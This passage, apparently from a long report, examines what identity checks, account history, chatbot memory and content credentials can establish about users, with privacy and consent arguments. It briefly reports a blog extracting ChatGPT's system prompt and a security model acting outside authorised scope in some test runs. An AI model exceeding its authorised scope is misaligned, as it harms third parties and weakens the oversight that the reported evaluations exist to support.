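Suppose a bank's security engineer has passed every check and has Red access through her employer. On Monday she asks for an exploit against one of the bank's own servers, which her manager has told her to test. On Tuesday she makes the same request about a supplier's server. She is still a real person with the same name and job, but the bank can't authorise an attack on someone else's machine, so the fourth fact is missing. On Wednesday she asks about the bank's server again, with permission, but this time she plans to sell whatever she finds, so only the fifth fact is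 missing.

A document check supports the first two facts by linking a real, named person to the account on the day of the check. Biometric Update writes that the process helps OpenAI determine whether an account belongs to a real user engaged in legitimate cybersecurity work. A passport is good evidence that the user is real, but it doesn't list the holder's employer or what they are working on.

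A passkey lets later sign-ins rely on that check. Its private key stays inside a physical device, which signs the user in only after confirming that the website is genuine. A thief who has copied a password or built a fake login page therefore can't get in. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body that promotes passkeys, argues that this makes vetted accounts harder to steal and resell. However, a passkey doesn't establish anyone's name, and it works just as well for a colleague who has borrowed the device.

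An employer can confirm the third fact and part of the fourth. The bank knows that the engineer works there, and it can authorise tests of its own systems but not of its suppliers' systems. It may not know what she asked the model this afternoon.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Document check | A real person exists and is the one named | Role, authorisation, intention |
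| Hardware passkey | The holder of the enrolled device is signing in | Who the holder is, and everything about the task |
| Employer's attestation | The person's role, and authority over the employer's own systems | Authority over other systems, intention |
| Account history | Whether this request fits past behaviour, which bears weakly on role and intention | Name, authorisation for a particular act |

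Suppose each of the five facts is 95% likely, given the ones before it. The probability that all five hold is then 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Even a perfect document check, which would make the first two certain, would raise this only to 0.95³, or about 86%.

Under its rules, OpenAI relies largely on the user's word for the last two facts. Approval does not authorise anyone to test systems they neither own nor have explicit permission to test. The abuse policy forbids dual-use activity carried out "with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". OpenAI's listed controls also include legal attestations, which are promises made by the user.

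Verified identity makes that promise more reliable. An anonymous user who breaks it can open another account, while a known one risks losing access or a job, or being taken to court. OpenAI accordingly speaks of basing access on accountability as well as verification. Identity can discourage people from acting on bad intentions without revealing those intentions, at least among people who have something to lose and have not passed the check under a stolen name.

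Newer safeguards try to address the fourth fact more directly. International Business Times reports that OpenAI added checks on whether GPT-6 Cyber's behaviour matches the user's authorisation. In OpenAI's tests, without the safety instructions used in deployment, the model went out of bounds in 0.07% of graded runs, against 5.51% for its predecessor. This is a large improvement in following instructions, but OpenAI describes the model as staying within the scope that researchers set, and a researcher can set a false one. If the engineer lists the supplier's server as hers to test, a model that follows her instructions perfectly will attack it.

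The supplier could settle the matter, since it knows whether it agreed. A provider might ask for a code on the target server, as web services do to check that someone controls a site. This would stop the engineer on Tuesday but make no difference on Wednesday, and an attacker who had already broken into a server could place the code there too.

### Account history and age prediction

A provider also knows what an account has done before. Suppose one user has spent six months repairing a program and now asks how a flaw in it could be exploited. Another opened an account yesterday and has asked for ways into the systems of four unrelated companies. Their latest requests may be identical, but most people would judge them differently.

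*Path to Astra* reports that Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts OpenAI assesses as higher risk, and that OpenAI considers more context when monitoring those accounts. OpenAI has also worked on safeguards that look across conversations, since someone can split a harmful project into parts that look harmless.

A passport comes from an outside issuer, and its holder can read it and show it to anyone. An account's history comes from the provider, which compiles it while the person uses the service. The person may not know which parts of it count and usually can't take it to another provider. A new customer has no history, however honest they are.

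One advantage of account history is that it keeps changing. The engineer's passport is the same on Wednesday as on Monday, but her account history may show a change in what she asks for. However, a patient attacker can build up a year of innocent requests.

A clean history is therefore only partial evidence of honest intent. Suppose 5% of the people who make a certain request are malicious, and that 90% of the honest ones have a long, clean history but only 30% of the malicious ones do. Among people with such a history, the malicious share falls from 5% to about 1.7%. That is still above the threshold of about 1% below which helping was worthwhile in the earlier example of 1,000 requests, but further evidence might bring it under.

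Age prediction applies the same kind of inference to everyone who uses a service. OpenAI introduced it in ChatGPT in January 2026 to estimate whether a user is under 18. It uses signals such as how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active and the user's stated age. An adult placed in the restricted version for teenagers can restore full access by verifying their age with a selfie.

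Daybreak requires a document before granting access and then monitors the account. Age prediction works in the reverse order, starting with the account and requiring stronger evidence only from people who dispute the result. This spares most adults an identity check, but it puts the burden of proving their age on adults whose habits resemble a teenager's. Suppose that 10% of users are minors, and that a system flags 90% of them along with 5% of adults. Of every 1,000 users, it flags 90 minors and 45 adults, so a third of the users it restricts are adults.

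Predicting intention is harder than predicting age, because developers can check the ages of a sample of users and measure how often the system is wrong. With intention, they mostly learn about the people who were caught. A successful attacker with an ordinary-looking account may stay in the data as an example of an honest user, and a wrongly suspected defender may leave.

### People who cannot verify

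Under Daybreak, a refugee with no document that the software accepts can't pass the identity check, and an independent researcher with no employer to apply on their behalf can't apply for Red. A researcher who publishes under a pseudonym, perhaps because a government dislikes the work, may not want to link it to a passport, but has to reveal that link, at least to OpenAI and its contractor. All of these people may defend systems that others rely on.

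The objection is that access then depends on identity documents and institutional ties, which are unequally distributed, when it was supposed to depend on trustworthiness. It also depends on money, since an individual needs a paid plan and a hardware key. Nationality may matter too, because the FIDO Alliance reports that OpenAI has tightened restrictions on high-risk jurisdictions, where honest defenders also live.

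Mistakes make this worse. According to OpenAI's help page in August 2026, a person who failed verification could neither retry nor appeal, and support staff could not override or explain the result. On the same page, OpenAI apologised to some Blue members who had lost access because of a fault in its own verification process. They could reapply, but OpenAI did not promise to restore their access.

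OpenAI anticipated the general objection in April. It wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that clear, objective criteria such as identity verification would avoid arbitrary decisions. It also wanted to automate those decisions over time. Requiring the same document from everyone is less open to favouritism than letting an official admit companies he already knows.

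OpenAI also offers help outside the upper tiers. Ordinary users can still ask for secure code reviews and patches, and OpenAI says its free scanning service has reached more than 1,000 open-source projects. It first committed $10 million in credits to security teams and now offers $1 billion in credits for defenders, according to its *Daybreak* page. International Business Times describes the programme as a subsidy for government agencies and essential-service providers with limited resources.

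These replies answer only part of the objection. Credits help a water company that can't afford the service, but they don't help a person who has no passport. Objective criteria ensure equal treatment only among people who can meet them. Not all of OpenAI's criteria are objective, either. Someone has to judge an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider ecosystem, and a bank can demonstrate that more easily than a volunteer who maintains one obscure piece of software.

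The providers' best remaining answer is that, as in the example of 1,000 requests, the people the tiers exclude would be refused without them too. That is plausible for the most dangerous functions but weaker for the work Blue covers, such as analysing malware, where OpenAI might instead relax the ordinary safeguards for everybody. A second route to approval would also help, such as a recommendation from maintainers who have worked with the applicant for years. They could vouch for the applicant's work and conduct, which a passport doesn't show.

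## The case for remembering the user

People who have worked with someone for years know whether that person is honest, what they are aiming for, what they have promised and what has gone badly before, and they advise accordingly. A chatbot without persistent memory starts each conversation with none of this information, even about a customer of three years. It therefore gives much the same answer to people who send it the same words, however different their lives are.

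The companies that build memory into chatbots argue that good advice depends on who receives it. On this view, a fact about the user can change which answer is right even when nobody doubts the user's identity or motives.

### The same question about fasting

Suppose two people each write, "I want to try a 24-hour fast this week. How should I plan it?" One is a healthy amateur cyclist who has fasted before. The other spent last year in treatment for anorexia, and told the chatbot so in March when she asked for help with a meal plan. The cyclist needs practical advice, such as choosing a rest day and drinking enough. Any fasting plan is bad advice for the woman in recovery, because going without food is part of the illness. A friend who knew her history would try to talk her out of fasting and encourage her to call her treatment team.

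A system that receives only the text cannot tell the two requests apart. It could still do reasonably well by warning everyone that people with a history of eating disorders should not fast, which gives the cyclist only one extra sentence to read. But the woman would have to apply the warning to herself, at a moment when she may prefer not to. The system could also ask about her history. An honest reply would settle the matter, but she might not give one, and few users would put up with questions about psychiatric treatment every time they mentioned a meal. Memory has an advantage here because she disclosed her history in March, when she wanted help, and the system can use it in June, when she might not repeat it.

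Memory also lets a system take a user's past promises into account. A man tells a chatbot in January that he has promised his wife to stop gambling, and in June he asks which of two poker sites has the better joining bonus. Without the earlier conversation, this would look like an ordinary consumer question. A system that remembers the promise can mention it or ask whether something has changed.

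Most of the makers' own examples are more ordinary. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which introduced a new version of ChatGPT's memory in 2026, compares two answers to a question about flash equipment for "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gives a generic checklist and the user has to work out what is compatible, while with memory it recommends a particular trigger for the user's camera, housing and flash. Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, makes Google's case with a search for running shoes, where people want the brands and styles they like rather than a list of bestsellers. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* has an example closer to the fasting case, in which a user's gluten allergy should affect the recipes Claude suggests.

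Memory also helps a company keep its customers, because a rival's chatbot starts out knowing nothing about them. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user writes that the old memory system was a big part of their reason for staying with ChatGPT. Claude and Gemini can now import memories from other assistants, which weakens this advantage a little.

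### From a conversation to the model's input

Chatting with a model doesn't change the model. A memory system instead keeps notes outside it and shows it some of them later. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HaluMem*, a test of such systems, distinguish four operations: extraction, updating, retrieval and question answering. With storage added, the fasting example goes through them like this:

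1. Extraction: a model reads the March conversation and picks out what may matter later, for instance "was in treatment for anorexia last year".
2. Storage: the system keeps this as a short plain-text entry, with metadata such as the date.
3. Updating: when the woman mentions in May that she has changed dietitians, the system revises or deletes the entry about the old one.
4. Retrieval: in June she asks about fasting, and the system looks for entries that bear on the question.
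5. Answering: the system places those entries in the model's input beside her question, and the model writes a reply.

Let *D* be all her past conversations and *q* her new question. The stored memory is *M* = *U*(*E*(*D*)), where *E* extracts entries and *U* updates them. The system retrieves *r* = *R*(*M*, *q*), and the model *A* produces the answer *A*(*r*, *q*).

The answering model receives *r*, never *D*. If extraction missed the anorexia, retrieving from *M* can't recover it. If the entry exists but the system doesn't connect "fast" with it, the woman still gets the cyclist's answer. The two failures look the same to her, which is why Chen and colleagues test each operation separately.

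### Entries, summaries, searches and connected accounts

The oldest design is a list of saved entries. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, mostly relied on strong cues such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". OpenAI now compares using it to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. Users can see what is on such a list, but entries become outdated, and people don't think to dictate every fact that might matter later.

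Users don't have to tell an assistant what to remember if it summarises their past chats. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which goes through a user's conversations and writes up what seems useful. The 2026 version also updates its notes as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8% between the two versions in OpenAI's own tests.

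Search-based memory keeps old conversations unchanged, and the model looks through them when needed. Claude's memory worked only this way in September 2025, when Willison, a software developer, asked it to list its tools. It had one for searching past conversations and one for fetching recent ones. Willison liked how transparent this was, because users could see on screen whenever Claude searched their history. Search retrieves the user's actual words, but only if the model searches for the right thing.

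Besides past chats, Gemini can draw on a user's Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube history and searches, and ChatGPT can use Gmail and uploaded files. These connected sources contain facts that the user never thought to mention to a chatbot, but people created these records for other purposes. Venkatachary admits that Gemini often treats a transaction record as proof of a completed act. For example, it may recommend the sequel to a book that the user bought but returned the next day.

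### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in late 2026

All three products now combine several of these methods. The companies' own help pages are the main sources on how they work: OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* gives the default setting for the UK.

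| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Varies with plan and region; improved memory off in healthcare and regulated workspaces | On for personal plans, off for Team and Enterprise | Memory on at its UK launch; connected apps for Personal Intelligence off |
| What users can read and edit | A summary that may omit details, plus any saved memories | Every saved topic | A memory summary, for eligible users |
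| Effect of deleting a chat | Separate saved memories remain | Memory entries remain | Gemini stops using that chat to personalise answers |
| Health information | Can enter memory if the user shares it | Stays out unless the user opts in | Gemini may use what the user said in chats |
| Chats that add nothing to memory | Temporary chat | Incognito chat | Temporary chat |

ChatGPT's improved memory keeps a broad summary up to date, though some users can return to the older list. ChatGPT shows which past chats, files or emails contributed to some answers, but OpenAI warns that this may not include every factor. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often without deleting it. To remove a saved memory completely, the user has to delete the entry, the chat where it first came up and any other copy in the summary, files or connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs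 of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Even with memory off, ChatGPT makes limited use of context in rare, high-risk situations.

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced Claude's memory system, which had rewritten a single summary of the user's chats every 24 hours. The new system saves separate topics during the conversation, so a new deadline mentioned in one chat is available in the next. Users can open, correct or delete each topic. One drawback is that deleting a conversation, which used to remove it from the summary, now leaves the topics it produced in place. Search over old chats is a separate feature for paying customers.

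Gemini generates what Google calls "personalised insights" from the chats in a user's activity record, which Google automatically deletes after 18 months unless the user chooses another period. Facts that users ask Gemini to save are kept until the user deletes them. Google tells users who want Gemini to forget a fact from a connected app to delete the chats that mention it and also disconnect the app, because Gemini could otherwise find the fact again in either. Gemini's voice mode gained access to these memories in 2026, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (2026).

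The health row of the table matters most for the woman who asks about fasting. By default, Claude would not have saved her illness in March. The first time Claude declines to save something sensitive, it shows a notice that would let her turn the setting on, but the setting would cover only what she said afterwards. Claude would not save some facts even if she asked, including criminal history and immigration status. Anthropic has good reasons to be cautious about saving sensitive facts, but the default excludes the fact that made memory valuable in her case.

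It could even make matters worse. If she also trains for long cycling races, Claude's memory might contain her training plan but not her anorexia, and Claude would then have more reason to answer her as it answers the cyclist than if it had known nothing about her.

Gemini's response is hard to predict. Google lets it use sensitive facts from chats, but Venkatachary writes that it is meant to avoid "proactive assumptions" about health while discussing it if asked, and it's unclear whether a question about fasting counts as asking. ChatGPT could have the fact in memory, but she couldn't be sure by checking its summary, which may leave out details that OpenAI's system treats as unsuitable for display.

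### What outsiders had to work out

None of these help pages explains in detail how a system decides which old facts are relevant. In 2025, *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, tried to reconstruct ChatGPT's design by getting the model to print its system prompt, the text that OpenAI places before each conversation. The printed text included numbered notes on the user's preferences, interests and past topics, many labelled "Confidence=high". It also included a section on about 40 recent chats, with everything the user had typed but none of ChatGPT's replies. ChatGPT knew nothing of three one-off conversations from about a year earlier, so the post concluded that the model could not search old chats.

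This is decent evidence, since the author checked it on two accounts, but a model can make up parts of a prompt when printing it. One printout mentioned three "memory-wipe events" that had never happened. OpenAI has also rebuilt the system since then, and users can now read a summary of notes that were hidden from them in 2025. They still have to guess how ChatGPT selects which memories to retrieve. When chiemi_baba asked about this on OpenAI's forum, in *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?*, another user could offer only an interpretation of the help page, which was that memory was never meant to be a complete searchable archive.

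### A selection and a log

Apart from search over old chats, a model chooses what to write into these products' memory, how to word it and when to replace it, whereas a log records everything in order.

Suppose the woman wrote in March, "I was in treatment for anorexia last year. My dietitian has me eating at fixed times and it's going well." A model might save "was in treatment for anorexia", "sees a dietitian" or "eats at fixed times". All three are true, but only the first clearly rules out helping her with a fast, and the last could make the fast look like a scheduling problem.

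Rewriting stored memories raises a similar difficulty. A system can tell from the date that a trip to Singapore is over, but not that someone has recovered from an eating disorder. If she says in May that she feels much better, the system might change "is recovering" to "has recovered", and the June answer would rest on the model's guess about her health.

A full transcript would preserve her exact words, their dates and their order, and would show whether each statement came from her or the chatbot. A reader could see that "much better" followed a good week and not a doctor's assessment. The transcript would still contain only what she chose to say, including her mistakes.

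The main technical drawback of a complete log is its length. Models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and Gemini 3 can take in a million at once. In the conversations that Chen and colleagues constructed for their test, a session averages about 8,300 tokens. At one such session a day, a user would fill Gemini 3's input in about four months, and the system would have to process all of it again before answering even a trivial question. Venkatachary says that emails and photos alone often exceed the limit "by orders of magnitude", which is why Google selects and condenses them first. A complete log also keeps everything the user would want forgotten, along with whatever they said about other people.

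Searching a stored transcript avoids most of the processing because the model reads only the passages the search returns. But Anthropic describes Claude as searching past conversations when the user asks about them. The woman planning a fast has no reason to ask about the conversation on her treatment, and may have a reason to avoid mentioning it.

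## The case against collecting more about people

Most people would object if a friend secretly read their diary to choose a better birthday present, even if the diary was accurate, the friend told nobody what it said, and the present was excellent.

Privacy advocates' strongest argument is that collecting or using a fact about someone can wrong that person even if the record is accurate and secure, and even if it helps the system give better answers. Advocates also often warn about leaks and errors, but better security and more careful record-keeping might prevent those.

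### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains what the friend did wrong without treating every disclosure as a loss of privacy. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, meaning a flow that fits the legitimate norms of its social setting, such as healthcare, work or friendship. Patients who describe their symptoms to doctors and tenants who show landlords proof of income therefore give up no privacy.

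Five parameters describe a flow of information: who it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the terms on which it is sent. Nissenbaum calls these terms the transmission principle. For example, the recipient may have to keep the information confidential, or the law may require the sender to provide it.

The woman from the previous section, who told a chatbot in March about her treatment for anorexia, asks it in July to write an email to her manager about moving to a project with less travel. The chatbot adds that she is recovering from an eating disorder, and she sends the email without noticing.

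| Parameter | Request for a meal plan in March | Email to her manager in July |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The woman | The woman |
| Sender | The woman | The chatbot, writing in her name |
| Recipient | The chatbot and the company that runs it | Her manager |
| Type of information | Treatment for anorexia | Treatment for anorexia |
| Transmission principle | She offers it to get safe advice about food | The chatbot adds it without asking her |

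The fact is still true, but three of the five parameters have changed. Her manager now knows something she might never have chosen to mention at work.

A medical fact can also affect a work task without reaching another person. If she asks whether to apply for a promotion, the chatbot might advise against it because of her illness and never say why. Nissenbaum describes senders and recipients by the roles they act in, and here the chatbot has changed roles, from helping with her diet to advising on her career. But using the March conversation to answer her question about fasting in June keeps the fact within her health care, so contextual integrity can support the use of memory there.

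*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) used the theory to analyse interviews with 12 disabled adults in the United States. When assessing what they told an assistant, the participants considered both a listener that would not judge them and a company that would hold their data. The assistant's memory saved them from explaining their needs repeatedly, but it also carried facts about their disabilities into conversations where those facts did not belong. The interviewer, who is also disabled, had seen an assistant put a stored fact about her typing speed into unrelated emails. The sample is too small to show how often this happens.

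Supporters of memory reply that users can switch it off or delete what it contains. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that such consent assumes people can understand every relevant fact when they agree. In March, the woman could not have foreseen the July email. People may not know that a record exists. Taheri and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, in which the system had created 96% of the entries without the user asking, and 35% of the users had health information in memory.

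Asking for permission each time may not solve the problem either. Four of the eight participants who discussed controls for individual statements with Taheri and colleagues declined them, preferring to control where a fact could be used and for how long.

### When respecting privacy takes more context

Suppose the woman asks the chatbot to write a message telling Sam why she can't travel next week. If Sam is the sister who drove her to the clinic, the message can mention her treatment. If Sam is her manager, it probably shouldn't. The request is the same either way, so the two cases form an indiscernible pair. Whether a flow of information is proper is itself a relational fact, and the chatbot can't determine it from the words of the request.

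Nissenbaum says all five parameters must be specified before anyone can tell whether a practice respects privacy. A chatbot designed to protect the woman therefore has a reason to find out who Sam is. But the answer is more personal information, partly about Sam, who may never have used the chatbot. A supporter of wider inputs could conclude that privacy itself requires collecting more information.

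That conclusion overlooks two alternatives. The chatbot could ask who Sam is and forget the answer afterwards, or it could leave health out of every message to other people unless the woman mentions it in her request. The second option needs no information about Sam. If it omits something she wanted to include, she can add it before sending, whereas she can't take back a disclosure. The rule works less well for advice to the woman herself. If the chatbot applied it to her question about fasting, it would ignore the health information that should decide the answer.

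The designers could also keep medical facts out of work tasks altogether, so that the model has none to disclose. *PersistBench* (2026) reports, based on extracted system prompts, that the leading assistants usually put a fixed set of memories into the model's input at the start of each conversation. The model then has to recognise which of them to ignore. It often fails on at least one test, the 2025 benchmark CIMemories. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) cites results in which leading models broke the benchmark's privacy norms at rates of up to 69%.

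### Function creep and the power of record holders

Function creep happens when people use records for purposes beyond the one that justified collecting them. It can happen without bad faith because, once a fact is on file, each new use takes little effort and may look reasonable on its own.

In October 2026, according to WITNESS's *Our Work on AI*, the human rights group WITNESS and Digital Medusa urged the European Commission not to adopt C2PA, the standard behind Content Credentials, for managing copyright. They argued that C2PA was designed to show where content came from, and that using it to manage rights could endanger creators' privacy, anonymity and safety. WITNESS has itself worked within C2PA.

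Publishers can fairly reply that usage rights were always one purpose of signing files. IPTC lists them among its three reasons for doing so, and many photographers want their names attached so that they get paid. But a photographer who signed a picture only to prove it was genuine did not agree to be listed in a register of owners.

World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, which Kate Kaye and Pam Dixon published in September 2025, is a detailed outside review of how much information the C2PA standard can carry. They read the specifications and developers' discussions and interviewed people who had worked with C2PA. The metadata can include precise coordinates, times, and camera and lens models, and companies had already connected C2PA to advertising systems and digital wallets. By design, any system in the chain can read all unredacted metadata, while an ordinary reader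 usually sees a short label. Kaye told Fortune (*Big Tech's C2PA content credentials standard for fighting deepfakes*, 2025) that many people who think of C2PA as a labelling system don't realise how much identifiable information it may hold.

C2PA (2024) anticipated some of this in its own assessment of possible harms, which included police use of combined data to target people and broad searches for content by location. It also warned that after someone deletes a sensitive manifest from a file, a validator might find a stored copy and reattach it. The system that recovers a press photograph's history on social media could therefore also restore a history that a dissident had tried to remove from her own file.

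Inference makes function creep harder to see. OpenAI's age prediction, for example, uses the times of day an account is active, which few people would consider sensitive, to estimate the user's age. Nissenbaum asks whether the norms for the original data are enough to govern what a company infers from it. She admits that her theory has trouble with the rawest data, such as mouse clicks and bare coordinates, because it has no evident meaning and so no norm covers it.

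Supporters of identity verification answer that they limit checks to high-risk uses. OpenAI, for example, asks for documents from people who want fewer refusals on advanced security work, but anyone can have their code reviewed without providing any. Function creep in that programme is still only a prediction. However, OpenAI can change the limit, and the people whose details are on record have little say in the decision.

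This argument from power applies even if the company never moves the limit. A provider that holds years of someone's questions can refuse, restrict or report that person, who usually can't see which entries counted against them. Nissenbaum makes a similar point about video cameras in public places. People can look back at passers-by who watch them in the street, but not at whoever is watching through a camera. This is a reply to defenders of the cameras, who say that passers-by could see the same people anyway. Nissenbaum (2004) had earlier called public surveillance an injustice and even tyranny in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*.

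This power is easier to challenge when the rules are public. When the World Privacy Forum finished its research, C2PA had disclosed little about who managed its trust list or how it tested applicants. It has since opened its conformance programme and published a list of approved products, including cameras. Photographers still can't see who has read or copied the metadata in their pictures.

### Chilled speech and identity checks

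A chilling effect occurs when people avoid saying or asking something lawful because someone may record it. Taheri and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind that suggests how large this effect could be. In the survey, 60% of respondents said they would prefer an AI reader to a human for sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents said they would prefer the AI reader if a technology company received the images. The gap is wide, though these are stated preferences and people often behave differently in practice.

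Memory is meant to help a chatbot give people more suitable answers, but it can also have a chilling effect, where people disclose less because they know a record is kept. Suppose 100 people recovering from anorexia each ask a chatbot for a meal plan. If it forgets every conversation, 80 mention their illness and get suitable plans. If they know it keeps a record, only 50 do. Memory may protect those 50 when they later ask about fasting, but the 30 who would otherwise have mentioned their illness get worse meal plans. A test of how well the chatbot uses its memories would miss this harm, because those 30 people's illness was never recorded.

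Identity and age checks can have the same effect on anyone with a reason to ask privately, such as a teenager who wants to know whether a parent's behaviour counts as abuse. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* describes how governments increasingly make people prove their identity before they view content. It compares mandatory provenance to making people prove their identity before they publish. The comparison depends on lawmakers adding identity to provenance rules, which Techdirt considers almost inevitable once the rules are mandatory. The European and Californian duties described earlier concern how content was made and don't require creators to give their names.

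WITNESS's *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide* (2025) urges social media platforms to resist pressure to tie accounts to individual identities, and to focus on distinguishing AI output from human activity. A platform may need to know that a person made a post without needing to know who. The same reasoning favours age checks that establish only whether someone is over 18.

Supporters again reply that checks can be limited to the cases that need them. Age prediction does spare most adults from showing a document, but it does so by analysing everyone's behaviour, so people who fear being watched may find it little better than being asked for a passport.

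### Witnesses who need to stay anonymous

Someone who films a massacre could be imprisoned or killed if they are identified. In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin (2026) imagines a photographer who documents human rights abuses and wants to show that she works for a news agency without revealing her name. The agency doesn't want to be able to identify her either, because a government could then force it to name her.

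C2PA's supporters have a substantial answer. Version 1.0 of the specification already allowed anonymous or pseudonymous signing and the redaction of sensitive details, as WITNESS's *Potentially Systematic Provenance and Authenticity Infrastructure* (2022) acknowledged. In January 2024, C2PA removed assertions about identified people from the core specification. According to the World Privacy Forum, its drafters called this a "philosophical change" intended to separate how a file was made from who made it. C2PA's guidance also calls for products to get creators' consent before collecting their data.

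The next month, however, a separate group formed to write an extension for identity. The extension can link a file to a social media account or a government document, and products can use it alongside the core standard. C2PA can advise manufacturers to make identity optional but can't force them to.

A report that WITNESS launched in July 2026, which Techdirt quotes at length, uses fictional scenarios to explore what might go wrong. In one, a documentary filmmaker enters her name while setting up editing software. By default, the software adds her name to every file she exports, and the setting that stops this is in a menu she has never opened. Months later, she films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip to a press freedom group, intending to stay anonymous. The file still includes her name, even though the record is correct and nobody has forged or stolen anything.

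Removing a person's name may not be enough to hide who they are, because details that are harmless separately can identify them when combined. Suppose a film carries the signature of an editing program with 5,000 users. If 2% of them work in the region shown, 100 people remain, and if 5% of those were there the week it was filmed, a government looking for the filmmaker has five suspects. C2PA lets creators redact a location, but the World Privacy Forum found that they can't redact the record of actions such as cropping, and that a redaction leaves a sign that something was removed.

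Checking a picture can also expose the person checking it. Techdirt quotes the WITNESS report's warning that some validators contact an outside server, which may log who checked which picture, where and when. Someone who checks whether footage of a protest is genuine might leave a record of having watched it.

These scenarios show what the technology permits, not how often it happens. C2PA's assessment rates the tracking of dissidents through stored manifests as high in severity but only low to moderate in likelihood. WITNESS still supports provenance. Its *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026) calls the infrastructure necessary but says it "cannot become surveillance infrastructure". In January 2026, WITNESS (2026) had asked the EU to keep personally identifiable information out of provenance data by default, which would have protected the filmmaker.

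### How a missing credential becomes suspicious

The usual reply to all these worries is that nobody has to use Content Credentials, but WITNESS (2021) saw early on that they might not stay voluntary. It argued that the tools should be optional and should not become a requirement, in law or in practice, for being trusted or visible online.

Signing can become obligatory without a law because each photographer who signs makes those who don't look more suspect. In the earlier example, a missing credential barely changed the odds that a picture was fake when photographers signed 10% of genuine pictures, but multiplied those odds by ten when photographers signed 90%. If 5% of all pictures are fake, the share of fakes among unsigned pictures rises from about 5.5% in the first case to about 34% in the second. A careful viewer then has good reason to doubt the pictures of a photographer who refuses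 to sign, even though she has done nothing different.

C2PA's assessment warns that people may presume media without credentials to be false, which it calls an "implied falsehood". It rates this problem highest on all five scales, including likelihood and disproportionate effect on vulnerable groups. It also foresees that creators may have to use credentials to sell their work or rank well on social media. The World Privacy Forum adds that C2PA's design treats a gap in a file's history as a sign of possible tampering, and that one camera maker planned to offer signing only to selected news organisations. Small outlets and bystanders could then lose credibility even though they never chose to opt out.

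Supporters of credentials want people to depend on them. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* welcomes the beginning of a shift from "supported" to "relied upon". As people rely more on credentials, going without one becomes a greater disadvantage, even though supporters can reply that the specification does not assess whether content is true and that viewers are responsible for what they infer.

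WITNESS argues that nobody should automatically discredit content that lacks provenance. Viewers who followed this as a general rule would ignore evidence, since a missing credential does become informative in the example. The rule is much more reasonable for footage from places where few people can sign safely. If witnesses in a war zone sign only 2% of their genuine pictures and the other numbers stay the same, about 5.1% of the unsigned pictures are fake, barely more than the 5% among all pictures. A viewer who applied the 34% figure from peacetime photography there would be far too suspicious of the people with the best reasons to stay anonymous.

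## The case that some decisive facts cannot be recorded

People who object to records on privacy grounds can accept that the records would be useful. Another objection is that some decisive facts cannot be recorded, so people could give up their privacy and the fact that decides the case would still be missing.

Suppose a food bank asks an AI system whether it may print a client's photograph on an appeal leaflet. The system receives the picture, a Content Credential showing that nobody has altered it, and a release form signed by the client. These records are all accurate, but printing the picture might still wrong her.

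The scope of the objection depends on two distinctions. The first is between facts that are merely unrecorded and facts that nobody could have recorded. If the photographer promised aloud to keep her face out of the picture, the promise is only unrecorded, since anyone in the room could have written it down. The second is between certifying a fact and supporting an inference to it. A record certifies a fact when someone in a position to know it vouches for it. If a volunteer watched the client sign, the form can certify that she signed, but it only supports an inference, though usually a good one, that she signed willingly.

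### Understanding and freedom in consent

Heidi Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, compares consent to magic because a person can remove someone else's obligation by an act of will or just a nod. Consent has this effect only under certain conditions. Tom Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, writes that sexual consent must be suitably informed, competent and free from duress, and the same conditions plausibly apply to consent to a photograph.

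The client could have signed the food bank's photo consent form without being informed, able to understand it or free to refuse. The signed form would look the same if she had thought the picture was for the food bank's own files, if she had been too ill that day to take in what she was reading, or if a volunteer had hinted that clients who refuse go to the back of the queue.

Philosophers also disagree about what consent is, and some theories allow a record to capture more of it than others do. According to the Mental View, consent is entirely a state of mind. Among its defenders, Hurd thinks this state is intending the other person's act, while Larry Alexander thinks it is intending to give up one's complaint against the act. According to the Behavioral View, consent also requires outward behaviour. Dougherty holds that it always requires public behaviour, and that when the stakes are high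 this behaviour must communicate the consent to the other person. In *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) agree with him that a promise doesn't exist until the promisor communicates it, but deny that the same is true of consent.

On the Mental View, the client's form is only evidence that she consented. On the Behavioral View, signing it could be part of consenting, so the form would record part of that consent. But both views also require that she understood what she was agreeing to and was free from pressure, and the form contains neither of these facts.

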